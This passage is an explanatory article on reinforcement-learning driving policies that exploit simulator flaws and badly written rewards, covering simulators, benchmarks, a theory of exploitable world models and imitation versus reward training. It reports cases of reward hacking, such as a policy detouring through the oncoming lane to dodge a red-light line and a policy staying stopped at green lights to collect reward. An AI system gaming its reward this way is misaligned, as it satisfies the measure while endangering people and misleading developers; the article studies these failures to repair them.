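# Driving policies that exploit flaws in the simulators they are trained in

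## What it means for a driving policy to exploit its simulator

A driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a vehicle observes into steering and acceleration. Such policies are commonly produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network by trial and error until its behaviour earns a high numerical reward. This method needs a great deal of driving, and early in training most of that driving is bad. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two policies that they eventually hope to put on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Each took eight to ten days of computing, during which one policy went through 630 years' worth of driving and the other 57. Researchers train in simulators because no test fleet can supply that much driving and nobody would let a half-trained network crash on public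 roads.

A simulator differs from the road in its physics, traffic, rules and sensors. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only there. A policy exploits its simulator when it depends on such behaviour, and it may drive badly or dangerously on the road.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Simulated time advances in steps, often of a tenth of a second. At each step the policy receives an observation, such as the car's speed, the positions of nearby vehicles, the road edges and the next waypoint, or perhaps a camera image. It returns an action, such as accelerating gently with the wheels turned two degrees to the left. The simulator then computes the next state, meaning where everything is one step later, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. The loop repeats until the episode ends, typically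 because the car has arrived, crashed or run out of time.

The people who build the training set-up write the reward function. In *Scenario Dreamer* (2025), a system for generating simulated road scenes, the policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching the end of the route, a penalty of 0.1 for a collision and a penalty of 0.05 for straying too far from the centre of the lane. The penalty for one collision is a tenth of the reward for finishing the route, and a collision does not end the episode.

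Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *DriveZero* (2026) uses γ = 0.99 with five steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its average return over many episodes.

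Most of the training set-ups described here use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This algorithm runs the current policy, compares each action's outcome with the return predicted by a second network, and makes the better-than-predicted actions somewhat more likely, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. PPO belongs to a family of methods that learn directly from experience without building a model of how the world works. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) found methods of this family in more than 80 per cent of the roughly 100 papers it surveyed. When PPO trains a policy in a simulator, the simulator supplies the consequences of every action and the reward function scores them, so nothing in the calculation refers to a real road.

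Imitation learning starts from recordings instead. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses N recorded situations sᵢ, each paired with the action aᵢ that a human or expert driver took. It adjusts the policy π to minimise the average mismatch, (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as ordinary supervised learning. Behaviour cloning needs no reward or simulator, and the sum doesn't include the consequences of the policy's own actions.

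Tests also differ in whether they include the consequences of the policy's actions. In an open-loop test, the car follows the human driver's recorded path, and the evaluator measures how close the policy's proposed path is to it. In a closed-loop test, the car goes where the policy sends it, so a small drift at one moment changes what the policy observes at the next. Reinforcement learning by nature trains policies in closed loop. Researchers often test policies trained by imitation in closed loop too, because a policy can match recorded paths well and still wander off the road when nobody corrects it. Exploits also require a closed loop, because a policy can benefit from a flaw in the simulated world only if its actions change that world.

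### Kinds of driving simulator

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes speed and realism as the two main demands on a simulator. They conflict because every detail requires computation at every step, and reinforcement learning needs billions of steps.

Abstract simulators leave out the most detail. They represent vehicles as boxes and roads as lines, with no camera images. The three most relevant here are Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPUDrive* what makes simulation slow. A road map with a point every ten centimetres has tens of thousands of points even for a small area, and a naive collision check compares every vehicle with every other. GPUDrive drops most of the points along straight stretches, which makes the map ten to fifteen times smaller but slightly distorts curves, and it rules out most pairs of vehicles before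 checking any of them closely. The simulator reaches over a million steps a second. On ten traffic scenes, a policy trained in it reached a 95 per cent success rate in under three minutes, compared with about ten hours in an older simulator without graphics-card acceleration.

PufferDrive is even faster. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that it runs roughly 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan, a simulator built for testing planners. They trained policies in it for 100 billion steps in about twenty hours on eight graphics cards. At a tenth of a second per step, that is about 300 years of driving.

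The simulators used to train driving policies leave out a lot. By default, cars in GPUDrive follow a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a vehicle as having two wheels and no tyre slip, so it goes exactly where its wheels point. A car that reaches its goal disappears from the scene. PufferDrive gives the policy the positions of vehicles hidden behind a lorry or a wall, which a real car's sensors could not detect, and the version that Distelzweig and colleagues used has no traffic lights or stop signs. Waymax has traffic lights but, by design, no cameras or other sensors. Episodes are also short, lasting 9.1 seconds each in the PufferDrive experiments of *Comfort by Construction* (2026).

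Designers must also decide how to control the other cars. They can replay recorded trajectories, which do not react to the policy (log replay), or use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. They can also have copies of the policy drive the other cars (self-play). *DriveZero* mixes log replay and IDM scenes in equal parts, while Sisask and colleagues train by self-play.

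CARLA, an open-source simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4, is much more detailed. It renders streets in three dimensions under changing weather and light, simulates cameras, lidar and radar, and models wheel friction, suspension and the car's centre of mass, as Delavari and colleagues describe. This detail makes it slow for large-scale reinforcement learning. Its towns are also artificial and its traffic follows simple rules, so the vehicles around the policy may not drive realistically even though the graphics are detailed.

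A third approach, neural reconstruction, fits a three-dimensional scene to camera or lidar recordings of a real street and renders new views from it as the simulated car moves. The images resemble the street, but their quality tends to fall as the car leaves the path that the recording vehicle drove. World models replace the hand-written simulator with a network, trained on recordings, that predicts what follows from the current scene and an action. Engineers don't have to specify the physics or how other drivers behave, but the quality of the predictions depends on the recordings, and in situations unlike any recording the predictions amount to guesses.

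These kinds overlap. *Pictura* (2026) draws PufferDrive's boxes and lines as plain coloured blocks from each driver's viewpoint, which gives the policy a perspective view without the computation that realistic graphics require. *Scenario Dreamer* uses a generative model to invent the roads and starting scenes, but its output is still abstract, with boxes and lane lines and no camera images.

### Three benchmarks

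Much of the evidence comes as scores on CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and the three measure different things.

In CARLA tests, a policy drives along set routes. The main result is a driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions such as collisions and running red lights. A policy can get a CARLA score without driving from camera images. Sisask and colleagues, for example, gave their policies the exact positions of other road users straight from the simulator.

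nuPlan is a dataset, a simulator and a scoring system in one. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built it from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and left out night and heavy rain. In closed loop the surrounding cars either replay the log or follow IDM; pedestrians and cyclists always replay the log. The score multiplies two parts. One is a product of pass-or-fail items, such as causing no collision and staying on the drivable area, so that a serious failure can bring the whole score to zero. The other is a weighted average of progress, distance in time from a collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. Papers usually report the result out of 100, often on a subset of 1,118 scenes named Val14. High marks there deserve some caution, since Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner that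 follows its lane and checks for collisions does almost perfectly.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a collection of recordings with no simulator of its own. It holds 103,354 traffic scenes from six American cities, and Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive all start their episodes from them. Distelzweig and colleagues put its size at over 570 hours, Fu and colleagues at over 250. At nine seconds each, the scenes total about 258 hours, so the larger figure probably counts the longer recordings they come from. Researchers usually report results on this dataset as collision rates, off-road rates and progress along the route. Even the recorded human drivers register a collision in about 0.6 per cent of Waymax scenes, because the boxes around vehicles are not quite accurate, so a policy's collision rate should be compared with that baseline.

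### Artefacts, exploits and their lookalikes

A simulator artefact is a property of the simulated world that real roads lack. One example is the phantom collisions in Waymax. Another is in GPUDrive, where mislabelled road edges in the Waymo data put about 2 per cent of the goals behind a barrier that no car may cross. Both artefacts make the simulated world harder than the real one, and a policy gains nothing from them.

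An exploit is learned behaviour that earns reward because of an artefact of the simulator and would do worse on a real road than an available alternative. The comparison with an alternative matters because a policy that drives badly everywhere has not exploited anything. A policy can exploit its simulator without intent, since training makes actions more likely when they score well, even if the simulator is wrong about those actions.

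The early policies of Sisask and colleagues are a clear example. They took sharp curves at speeds no real car could hold, because PufferDrive put no limit on tyre grip. A car that corners faster reaches its next waypoint sooner, and discounting makes earlier rewards worth more. On a real road, the same action would make the car run wide. The policies could always have slowed down instead.

Two other failures can look like simulator exploitation from the outside. One is a badly written reward. The same policies often drove past stop signs without stopping, unless another vehicle was approaching. Their reward had no term for stopping there, a deliberate omission because the map of Tartu did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. The same reward would also favor this behavior in a policy trained on real roads, so the behavior does not depend on the simulator.

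The other lookalike is an ordinary transfer error, in which the policy gained nothing from the mismatch. Steering in CARLA follows more complicated dynamics than steering in PufferDrive. Until Sisask and colleagues began to vary the strength of steering and acceleration during training, their policies turned too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. The policies had to fit their steering to PufferDrive's simulated car, but this was not a shortcut, because they could have collected the same rewards with different wheel angles if that car had steered like CARLA's.

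A behaviour is an exploit if it would stop earning extra reward once the simulator was corrected to match the road, with the reward function unchanged. The impossible cornering is an exploit because it stops earning extra reward once tyres can slip. Ignoring stop signs would still earn extra reward, so the fault lies in the reward function. The steering error never earned extra reward, and a policy retrained in the corrected simulator would steer differently and score about as well as before.

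Corrections should aim to match the real road, not a second simulator. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that in about 84 per cent the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their training penalised a car for touching the line on red. They suspect that CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction. The drop in score shows that the two rules differ. Whether the policy did anything wrong depends on which rule is closer to the traffic code, and that is not necessarily CARLA's.

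Many real cases involve both a flaw in the simulated world and a badly written reward. In the remaining violations, the car swung into the oncoming lane to get round the end of the stop line that triggered the penalty. Either a longer line or a penalty for entering the junction on red would have removed the incentive. Sisask and colleagues call this reward hacking, a term that papers apply to both kinds of flaw. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses "reward hacking" only for a wrong reward and "model exploitation" for cases where a wrong model of the world ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality.

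The difference matters mostly for choosing a repair. Better tyre physics can slow a policy down in curves, but making it stop at stop signs requires a new reward term. Nobody has a fully corrected simulator in which to run the test, but researchers can correct one suspected property, train again and see whether the behaviour's advantage disappears. This method only works for properties that someone already suspects.

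## Why reinforcement learning exploits simulators more than imitation does

How much a simulator's flaws matter depends largely on whether a driving policy is trained with rewards or by imitation. Behaviour cloning, a form of imitation, raises the probability of actions that people took on real roads. Those people knew that tyres slip, so their actions take account of physics that a simulator may leave out. If PufferDrive lets a car take a sharp bend at a speed that would be impossible on a real road, behaviour cloning doesn't encourage the policy to do so, because nobody in the recordings did.

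Reinforcement learning searches all the actions that the simulator allows and reinforces those that increase the policy's reward. Early in training the policy acts almost at random, so over billions of steps it will eventually take a bend too fast and collect any extra reward that a flaw in the simulator gives for doing so.

Imitation gives this protection only if the demonstrations come from real roads. Rahmani and colleagues describe Roach, a policy that researchers trained with PPO and then used as the expert for other policies to imitate. A policy that imitates such an expert can copy its exploits too. Adversarial imitation also protects only partly, because it runs the policy in a simulator. A second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from human recordings, and the policy learns to drive in ways that the network classifies as human. The policy could still exploit the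 simulator, but only in ways that pass this test.

### When a simulator ranks two policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the idea into a definition. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. The simulator is one such model and the real road is another. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, and keep the reward function the same in both worlds. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

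J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_road(π′) > J_road(π).

In the impossible cornering that Sisask and colleagues saw, π is the policy that takes the bend at full speed and π′ is the one that slows down. Only the ranking of the policies by return matters here. A simulator that doubled every return would be harmless because the ranking would stay the same, but one that gave nearly the right return for every policy could still rank two of them in the wrong order.

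The paper's main theorem is that exploitability is almost unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. If the set contains an open subset, meaning some policy and every version of it with slightly different action probabilities, then any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set meets this condition when action probabilities can vary freely in every state. A set of ten fixed policies does not meet it, and for finite sets the paper finds no simple condition that guarantees safety.

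If a small change to a policy raises its value in the simulator but lowers it on the road, the policies before and after the change form a misranked pair. Avoiding such pairs entirely requires both values to rise fastest in the same direction at every point, and the paper shows that the simulator and the road must then rank all policies identically. The result also holds if one considers only policies whose value is within a fixed margin of the best, so excluding bad policies doesn't prevent misranking.

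The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable, and a policy that observes the full state. Real driving has continuous positions and hidden pedestrians, and the paper leaves those extensions to future work. The theorem also proves only that a misranked pair of policies exists. The two might differ by a trivial amount, and training might never reach either.

To separate trivial disagreements from serious ones, the paper introduces a tolerance ε and asks when no pair of policies is misranked by more than ε in both worlds. The answer depends on the simulator's error δ, which is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to what happens next. It also depends on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that count. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds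 as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). *DriveZero* uses a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or twenty seconds at five steps a second, and a maximum possible return of 100. Ruling out misrankings larger than 10 would require δ to be at most about 0.0011.

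No driving simulator comes close to that. If its physics is deterministic and it puts the car a centimetre from where a real car would be, the two predictions do not overlap and δ takes its maximum value of 1. The safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. For a tolerance of 10 that means 11 steps, over which the return cannot exceed 11, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The relation between error and horizon is more useful. By the simpler rule, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the largest misranking the bound permits a hundred times bigger, so making a policy more far-sighted also gives small simulator errors more time to add up.

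### What an anchor does to an exploit

When a simulator ranks a bad action above a good one, the harm depends on the training method. Suppose an exploit earns 2 more points of reward than normal driving in simulation but 50 fewer on the road, and human demonstrators do the same thing 0.1 per cent of the time. A policy trained only to maximise simulated reward will choose the exploit every time, while one trained to imitate the demonstrators will choose it 0.1 per cent of the time.

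Developers can also combine the two methods by fitting an anchor policy to human driving and penalising the new policy for departing from it. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the best policy has a simple form:

probability of an action ∝ anchor probability × exp(reward / λ).

A large λ keeps the policy close to the human anchor, and a small one leaves the reward in charge.

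| Training method | How often the policy exploits | Average gain in simulation | Average loss on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Anchor, λ = 1 | 0.7% | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| Anchor, λ = 0.5 | 5% | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| Anchor, λ = 0.2 | 96% | 1.9 | 48 |
| Reward alone | 100% | 2 | 50 |

At λ = 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of the exploit by e⁴, or about 55. At λ = 0.2, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which outweighs the demonstrators' reluctance to use the exploit. The policy becomes more likely than not to exploit when λ falls below about 0.29, so a modest reduction in λ can turn a policy that usually avoids the exploit into one that almost always uses it.

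The formula doesn't include the loss of 50, so a developer who tunes λ by simulated score will see the score improve all the way down the table and choose the worst policy for the road. But a stronger anchor would also suppress a real improvement on human driving, and to the same degree as the exploit, if that improvement also earned 2 more and was just as rare among demonstrators. Developers face the same trade-off in self-play, where an anchor can keep copies of one policy from settling on conventions that no human driver shares.

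### Exploitation and capability

Experiments can test whether training finds the misranked policies. Four years before the theorem, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied a similar question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, with wrong rewards instead of wrong simulators. They trained policies in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards across these settings, each an imperfect stand-in for a true reward that they calculated separately. They then made the policies more capable, mainly by making the networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

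In one traffic task, cars on a slip road had to merge onto a busy highway. The policy set the acceleration of the automated cars, while the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the rest. The policy was rewarded for high average speed, as a proxy for the true aim of short journeys. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the slip road and never let them merge. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, but average journey time also rose because the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

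True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell abruptly at some network size, where the policy's behaviour visibly changed. Pan and colleagues found similar effects when they increased other kinds of capability. When they let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward hardly changed but the true reward dropped. Longer training in Riverraid improved both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the settings, so the fact that a simulator's scores usually agree with road results may not be enough reason to trust it.

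The merging policy exploits a badly written reward, not the simulator, since stopping on a real slip road would also raise the average speed. Pan and colleagues did find one real simulator exploit, in the game Riverraid. They rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some policies used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running.

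They also tried to catch bad policies automatically, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that a person had judged acceptable. Each detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* connects these results to simulators by proving that for every case of model exploitation, one can construct a wrong reward that misranks the same two policies. The reverse does not always hold. Its theorem also covers wrong rewards. This is consistent with the four proxies that did no harm, because the theorem guarantees only that some pair of policies is misranked, while Pan and colleagues measured the policies that training produced. Nobody has proved that exploitation of simulators must grow with capability, but the experiments make it a reasonable expectation, and current driving policies train for billions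 of steps.

### How imitation fails

Cloned policies are trained only on situations that human drivers got into. A small steering error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where another error is more likely, so errors compound. A policy that has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, and never recovers from one, spends on average about 5 steps off course in a 100-step drive and about 19 in a 200-step drive. Doubling the length of the drive therefore nearly quadruples the time spent off course. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the general result that the worst-case loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

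The best-known remedy is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested partly on steering a car in a racing game. The learner drives, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, this is no better than cloning in the worst case, but that case assumes mistakes that nobody could undo. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that if an expert could recover from any single mistake with limited extra loss, DAgger's total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square. An expert can usually recover this way after drifting towards the edge of a lane, but may not be able to after pulling out in front of a lorry.

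The extent to which long drives cause cloning's problems is less settled than the textbook account suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) accepts that compounding error has appeared in many experiments, but notes that comparisons favouring DAgger typically did not isolate the effect of the training loss function.

A cloned policy can also learn the wrong thing from good data. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats its previous action matches the driver at every step but one, but on the road it would never start moving. They call this the copycat problem and expect it when expert actions change slowly and the policy can infer its last action from recent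 observations.

The measurements come from six simulated robots, not cars, and use a small network trained to predict each action from the previous nine. On every robot, the cloned policy was more predictable than the expert it had copied, and on the humanoid the prediction error was about 38 times smaller. The more repetitive policies also tended to perform worse, and some clones of a running robot never started moving.

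The problem persists in current driving research. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes how a policy that receives its own speed as an input tends to keep that speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The proposed remedy is to train the network to interpret camera images first and add speed as an input only afterwards.

Open-loop tests tend to miss both compounding error and the habit of copying the previous action. Reinforcement learning is less prone to both because the policy trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, and a car that never leaves the traffic light earns no reward for progress.

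### Why developers accept the risk

Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) makes the most substantial case for adding reinforcement learning. It argues that human recordings contain plenty of ordinary driving but very few near-disasters, so imitation has the least data where mistakes are most dangerous. Imitation also doesn't explicitly penalize collisions. Clipping a pedestrian may be almost as close to what the human did as passing with ten centimetres to spare.

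They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate network, trained on human labels, scored each segment by how likely an existing Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash there. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises

average discounted reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded human actions,

so λ again sets the pull towards human driving. The reward was deliberately simple, with penalties for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. The simulated car followed a kinematic bicycle model and the traffic was log replay.

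The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10 per cent of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver. MGAIL is a form of adversarial imitation.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
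| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than the better imitation method. Over all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and got further. Reinforcement learning alone did badly on ordinary driving. It swerved, accelerated abruptly and gave steering commands at the limits of what the simulator allowed. In one scene it slowed down in an intersection and a replayed car hit it from behind. It also made little progress, at least partly because the main experiments did not reward progress. In a separate test with BC-SAC, a small progress reward helped considerably, but a large one made safety worse.

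*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) later reported a less favourable trade-off. The researchers took recorded Waymo scenes and gave the car new destinations, so that continuing as before would often be wrong. Their imitation planner reached 31 per cent of the goals, even though it could pick whichever of its predicted paths ended nearest the goal. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 50 per cent, but collisions rose from 16 to 22 per cent and road departures from 9 to 27 per cent. The paper describes the combination as safer, but these figures do not support that. Some of the increase may be because the imitation planner got stuck in 45 per cent of scenes, which gave it less opportunity to crash. Reinforcement learning alone reached only 4 per cent of the goals, but it probably had too little training for a fair judgement.

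Waymo's 38 per cent figure is good evidence that reward helps in rare situations, but Lu and colleagues measured it in the same simulator they used to train the policy. Although the test segments were new, the physics and the unresponsive traffic were the same, so exploiting either would have counted as an improvement. The simulator also made some failures look worse than they were. In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that Lu and colleagues examined, a replayed vehicle hit the policy's car after that car had departed from the recording, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL.

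The imitation term in BC-SAC protects against simulator flaws only in situations found in the recordings. Elsewhere, the policy relies mainly on reward. Lu and colleagues intend this, because they want reward to guide the policy in rare situations. But with log replay, the simulated traffic is also least realistic in those situations, so the imitation term has the least influence where the simulator is most likely to reward the wrong behaviour.

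## Encoding traffic rules and rewards

A simulator encodes a traffic rule as a piece of geometry, such as a line or polygon, that determines when a car has broken the rule, and a number in the reward function that sets the penalty. Human drivers know what a red light is for, but a policy is trained only on the geometry and the penalty, so it can escape the penalty by avoiding the geometry just as well as by obeying the rule.

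### From a city map to a reward

Sisask and colleagues loaded a high-definition map of Tartu, with 436 km of lanes, into a modified version of PufferDrive. The map shows lanes as centrelines, and traffic lights, crosswalks and signs as short lines that mark where a car stops when it has to. Every stop sign counts as a yield sign.

Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and involves 32 vehicles in a 200-metre-wide square section of the city. In half the episodes the traffic lights are off. In the rest they change at random, and each colour lasts between half a second and ten seconds.

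The policy receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint, and the waypoints lie about five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision at v metres per second subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v), and touching a red stop line subtracts a separate fixed amount. Much smaller terms reward the car for staying near the centre of its lane, pointing along it and moving, and penalise harsh acceleration. Most of the reward weights vary at random from driver to driver, and the policy receives them as inputs, so a single network learns both cautious and reckless driving. For testing, the researchers set the weights to their maximum, where C and the red-light penalty both equal 1.

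They trained two small networks of about 600,000 parameters each. One uses Deep Sets, an architecture that compresses the nearby objects into a single summary, and the other is a Transformer, which can relate the objects to one another. The obvious comparison is Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that trained a network ten times larger on CARLA's own maps.

On three sets of CARLA routes, the Transformer's driving scores were 29, 17 and 23 out of 100. Deep Sets scored 30, 27 and 18, and Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92. Infraction penalties account for much of the gap. On the first set, the Transformer completed 84 per cent of the route on average, but penalties cut its score by more than half. In Waymax, with IDM traffic, the Transformer collided in 2.2 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.4 per cent for Gigaflow.

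### Going round a red light

The Transformer ran red lights dozens of times as often as Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 violations, and about 16 per cent of them were the detour through the oncoming lane.

The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. It detects a violation by checking at each step whether the rectangle representing the car touches a red line. The detour works because a car that steers left into the oncoming lane, passes the end of the line and returns to its route enters the junction on red without touching the line.

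A rough calculation from the published weights suggests why this increases the reward. At the strictest setting, the penalty for driving over the line is 1. Waiting ten seconds delays about two waypoints, worth 0.5 together. If the simulator compares the car's heading with the direction of the oncoming lane, the penalty for each second on the wrong side is up to 0.25, but at most 0.025 for half of the drivers in training. Those drivers lose far less reward from a two-second detour than from a long wait, if there is no oncoming traffic.

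This is an exploit because the extra reward depends on the length of a line. A real red light applies to the whole approach, so if the geometry were corrected, the detour would be penalized as much as driving straight over the line. The policy could also have waited for the light to change.

In the other 84 per cent, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red. These cases are not exploits, because the policy gained nothing from the mismatch between the training rule and CARLA's, and crossing on green is allowed on real roads. Some of these cars may have crossed on yellow, which the reward did not penalise. If a driver could have stopped safely, the missing penalty would be a gap in the reward, which would encourage the same behaviour on real roads.

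The short line doesn't fully explain the exploit. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow represented lights and penalties in much the same way, yet it committed almost no red-light violations. Even counting only the detours, the Transformer's violation rate would still be dozens of times higher than Gigaflow's.

### Testing the repair

Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for running a red light. They have not yet trained a policy with it.

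Suppose the simulator applies the penalty at every step that a car spends in the junction on red. A car that enters on green and waits to turn left would then be penalized when the light turns red. Since the lights in training change at random, this repair would give the policy a new incentive to avoid the penalty by rushing through junctions or hesitating at green lights.

Penalizing the car once, based on the light's colour when the car enters, avoids this problem. But the simulator must still determine which light applies. If it uses the light for the lane the car currently occupies, no light applies to a car that detours through the oncoming lane, so the car avoids the penalty. The simulator should therefore use the light for the road on which the car approached.

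If the stop line extended across the whole road, cars leaving the junction would cross it too, often on red, because that is when traffic from the side streets turns into the road. The penalty would therefore have to apply only to cars travelling towards the junction.

### Rules without a reward

The reward had no term for stopping at stop signs, which makes the policy's stop-sign violations easier to explain. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 of them. In 62 per cent, the policy's car did not have to interact with any other vehicle at the junction. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

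Most of the first group would have been acceptable at a yield sign, which is what the researchers intended. The last group would be wrong at either sign. The reward also had no term for yielding. It only penalized collisions, which a policy can avoid without learning who has priority. In 63 constructed meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, neither car crashed, but the car on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car yielded in only one of the 63 meetings.

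The car learned other rules without a dedicated reward. In 127 of 128 constructed scenarios, it moved into the correct lane before turning. It was less consistent with pedestrians. It stopped for 39 per cent of those waiting at a crosswalk, and when they were already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15 per cent of cases.

A reward for yielding is hard to write. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for determining whether a car yielded at a line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data instead. One difficulty is that the answer depends on what the other driver would have done if the car had not been there.

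Adding a reward term for good behaviour can also create a new loophole. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, retrained Roach, the PPO-trained expert, with its original reward. At every step, that reward favours matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. In CARLA, lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, the policy learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and collect more reward during the next red. In many training runs it eventually stopped doing this, but a finished policy still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light. The fault is in the reward, since waiting at a real junction with similar timing would bring just as much reward.

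Their alternative pays almost entirely for progress:

reward at each step = percentage of the route completed in that step × soft penalties − terminal penalty.

The soft penalties for offences such as speeding are factors between 0 and 1. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and incurs a penalty of 1. A route contains only 100 points, so a policy cannot earn more by waiting.

The simpler reward gives less guidance, and at first it led to a driving score of only 21, compared with 34 for Roach's. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the data used in each training update, the simpler reward's score rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2. With 300 million steps of experience and several other changes, their policy reached 64. A rule-based planner still did better, at 73.

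### Checking a reward before training

Designers can find many of these problems on paper. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight sanity checks and applies them to published driving rewards. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw, while failing any of the others is a warning. The right-hand column below applies the checks to the Tartu reward. It is an interpretation of the published terms and comes from neither paper.

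| Check | What to look for | The Tartu reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Payment for how to drive instead of for results | Rewards for lane position and heading |
| Preference order | A worse trip that scores higher | Passes: a crash scores below staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving pays despite frequent crashes | Tolerates about one crash every 400 m |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that increases reward | The detour round the stop line |
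| Missing attribute | A result with no term | Stopping at stop signs, yielding |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms for the same result | Two terms pay for pointing along the lane |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the policy looks good | Terms largely follow Gigaflow's |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the task | Gigaflow's own account of stop lines is inconsistent |

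The check on preference order compares a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. People prefer the parked car. The reward in the original CARLA paper gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed, and takes away 2 for moving fully into the wrong lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, with a final speed of 60 km/h and a crash in the wrong lane, Knox and colleagues calculate

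crash: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
parked: 0
completed trip: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.

The reward is therefore much higher for the crash than for staying parked. Seven of the nine rewards that could be tested this way have the same flaw.

The check on risk tolerance asks how often a car could crash before the reward favoured staying parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

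parked = p × completed + (1 − p) × crash.

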